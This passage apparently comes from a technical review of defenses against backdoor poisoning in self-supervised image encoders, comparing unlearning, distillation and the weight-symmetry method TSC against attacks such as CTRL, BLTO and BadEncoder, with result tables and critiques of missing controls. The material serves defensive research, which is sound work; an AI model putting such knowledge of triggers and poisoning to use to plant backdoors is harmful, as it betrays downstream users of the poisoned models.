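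The defender in this test also had an unrealistic amount of data, the whole clean CIFAR-10 training set with its labels. A defender with that much data could discard the encoder and train a supervised classifier from scratch. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.1% accuracy for such a classifier, well above the 80.3% left after unlearning.

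Unlearning with less data can badly damage the encoder. Peng and colleagues applied I-BAU to a CIFAR-10 encoder attacked with BadEncoder, using 5% of the clean downstream data. On STL-10, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 12.4%, but accuracy also fell from 76.7% to 30.1%.

Distillation worked much better against the visible Noisy Alignment attack. When Chen, Gui and colleagues gave the defender 25%, 10% or 5% of the data as clean images, the ASR fell below 1%, about chance level on ImageNet-100, but they describe the loss of accuracy as significant. Sun and colleagues' student model lost only 1.5 points of accuracy, probably because it trained on a full clean dataset.

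### When the trigger also fools clean encoders

Distillation may have removed BLTO's backdoor completely, since the student's ASR of 81.1% is within the range for BLTO's trigger on clean CIFAR-10 encoders. But the student may instead have inherited part of the backdoor from the teacher's outputs on clean images. Distilling a clean teacher in the same way and testing the same trigger on its student could separate the two explanations. If both students had an ASR of about 81%, none of the backdoor would be left.

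Removing a backdoor can therefore lower the ASR only to the rate for a clean encoder. On CIFAR-10, BLTO would still keep most of its original ASR. On ImageNet-100, the trigger seems to depend more on the poisons, so removal should lower the ASR more, but Sun and colleagues ran these three tests only on CIFAR-10.

To lower the ASR below the clean-encoder rate, a defender has to make the encoder resist adversarial perturbations in general. Adversarial unlearning is meant to do this, which may be why it was the only defense that brought BLTO's ASR below 80%.

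### The weight-symmetry defense

Peng and colleagues' defense, TSC, removes a backdoor without searching for the trigger. It needs a small set of clean images, which can be unlabeled because TSC uses the encoder's original training loss.

The method relies on a symmetry in neural networks. If an engineer reorders the neurons in one layer and reorders the next layer's weights to match, the network still computes the same function. But averaging the weights of the original and the reordered copy can produce a very different function.

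For example, suppose one neuron takes input a and has output weight 2, while another takes input b and has output weight 3. For positive inputs, the network computes 2a + 3b. Swapping the neurons doesn't change the output. But if we average the original and swapped networks weight by weight, both neurons take (a + b)/2 with output weight 2.5, and the network computes 2.5a + 2.5b.

TSC connects two sets of weights, θ_A and θ_B, by a curve:

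γ(t) = (1 − t)² θ_A + 2t(1 − t) θ_M + t² θ_B

Each value of t between 0 and 1 gives a complete network. The defender trains the middle weights, θ_M, so that networks along the curve have a low loss on clean images. The procedure has two stages:

1. Copy the suspect encoder and reorder the copy's neurons to match the original as badly as possible. Train a curve between the two on clean images and take a network from partway along it. The backdoor should be weak there, because nothing in the training preserves it, but clean accuracy suffers too.
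2. Reorder this network's neurons to match the original as well as possible. Train a second curve between the two and take a network from partway along that one, which recovers much of the accuracy.

For self-supervised encoders, Peng and colleagues used t = 0.25 and repeated both stages once. At that point on a curve, the original weights contribute 56%, the middle weights 38% and the weights at the other endpoint 6%.

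They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an upper bound on the loss along such curves is higher when the endpoints' neurons match badly. A higher bound does not guarantee a higher loss, and the bound rises for clean images as well as triggered ones. The evidence that TSC removes backdoors therefore comes from the experiments.

### How well it removed CTRL's backdoor

Peng and colleagues tested TSC against CTRL on SimCLR encoders, giving the defender 5% of the clean training images (2,500 for CIFAR-10). They compared it with SSL-Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and then trains the encoder to ignore it, and with MCR, an older method that draws a curve between the suspect encoder and a slightly fine-tuned version of it.

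| Pretraining data → test data | Accuracy before → after TSC | ASR before | ASR after MCR | ASR after SSL-Cleanse | ASR after TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 84.7% → 82.3% | 93.8% | 44.6% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 74.7% → 71.3% | 25.6% | 13.7% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 → traffic signs | 72.7% → 71.0% | 41.8% | 24.5% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 60.4% → 58.9% | 62.6% | 32.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
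| ImageNet-100 → ImageNet-100 | 43.7% → 41.8% | 42.5% | 34.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet-100 → STL-10 | 75.0% → 72.1% | 17.3% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet-100 → traffic signs | 63.6% → 60.7% | 68.2% | 50.4% | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-100 → house numbers | 56.7% → 54.4% | 90.8% | 52.8% | 10.0% | 1.2% |

TSC brought the ASR below 8% in every case and lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.4 points. SSL-Cleanse did about as well. These results are the best evidence that a victim can remove CTRL's backdoor from a finished encoder.

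It is less clear whether TSC's reordering step is necessary. Over two rounds, TSC trains four curves for 200 passes each over the clean images, 800 in total. Ordinary SimCLR training of the same length on the same images might also have weakened the backdoor. MCR's partial success suggests that clean training accounts for some of the effect.

Peng and colleagues' attack also differed from the original CTRL. On ImageNet-100, they doubled the trigger's strength for the last 300 of 1,000 training passes, which an attacker who can only plant images normally could not do. They also report the poisoning rate inconsistently, as 5% in the results table and 0.5% in the description of the setup. The lower figure is more likely, because 5% of ImageNet-100 would be about 6,500 images and the target class has only about 1,300.

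The high success rates on traffic signs and house numbers need a control too. Neither dataset contains the target classes, "airplane" and "tench" (a fish), so Peng and colleagues added pictures of them. A photograph of an airplane looks very different from a house number, and a classifier might put any digit with a strange texture in the added class. They do not report how often the trigger causes images to be classified as the target when the encoder is clean.

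### The cost of removal as a precaution

A victim rarely knows whether an encoder has a backdoor. When Peng and colleagues applied TSC to unpoisoned encoders, accuracy on the three downstream tasks fell by 3 to 5 points for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, and by 6 to 7 points in the ImageNet-100 tests.

Removing a backdoor can reduce accuracy much more if the defender lacks data like the original training set. Peng and colleagues also used TSC on a CLIP encoder attacked with BadEncoder. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and the defender had about 120,000. The attack success rate fell from at least 98% to at most 5.3%, but CLIP's accuracy when classifying CIFAR-10 images by matching them to class names also fell, from 70.0% to 41.6%. Peng and colleagues think the encoder forgot features that were rare in the smaller dataset.

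They did not test TSC on BLTO. The closest result is for Narcissus, the optimized trigger for supervised learning. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, TSC lowered the attack's ASR from 82.9% to 7.9%. A trigger that fooled most clean classifiers should have kept a high ASR, so Narcissus seems to have depended mainly on its backdoor in this test. TSC may lower BLTO's ASR less, because BLTO's trigger fools clean CIFAR-10 encoders.

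### Longer fine-tuning and distant tasks

The fine-tuning test for CTRL used a small network, a ResNet-18, and the same dataset for pretraining and the downstream task. Fine-tuning on a distant task, such as reading medical scans, would probably change the encoder more and so be more likely to disturb the backdoor. Peng and colleagues tested CTRL on distant tasks, but they froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier.

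None of these papers tests CTRL or BLTO after long fine-tuning of the whole model, or after fine-tuning a large encoder. It would be useful to fine-tune a poisoned and a clean encoder on the same labeled images and measure the same trigger's ASR on both at regular intervals. If the two rates converged at a low level, fine-tuning would have stopped the attack, but if they converged at a high level, it would have removed the backdoor while the trigger still worked on both encoders.
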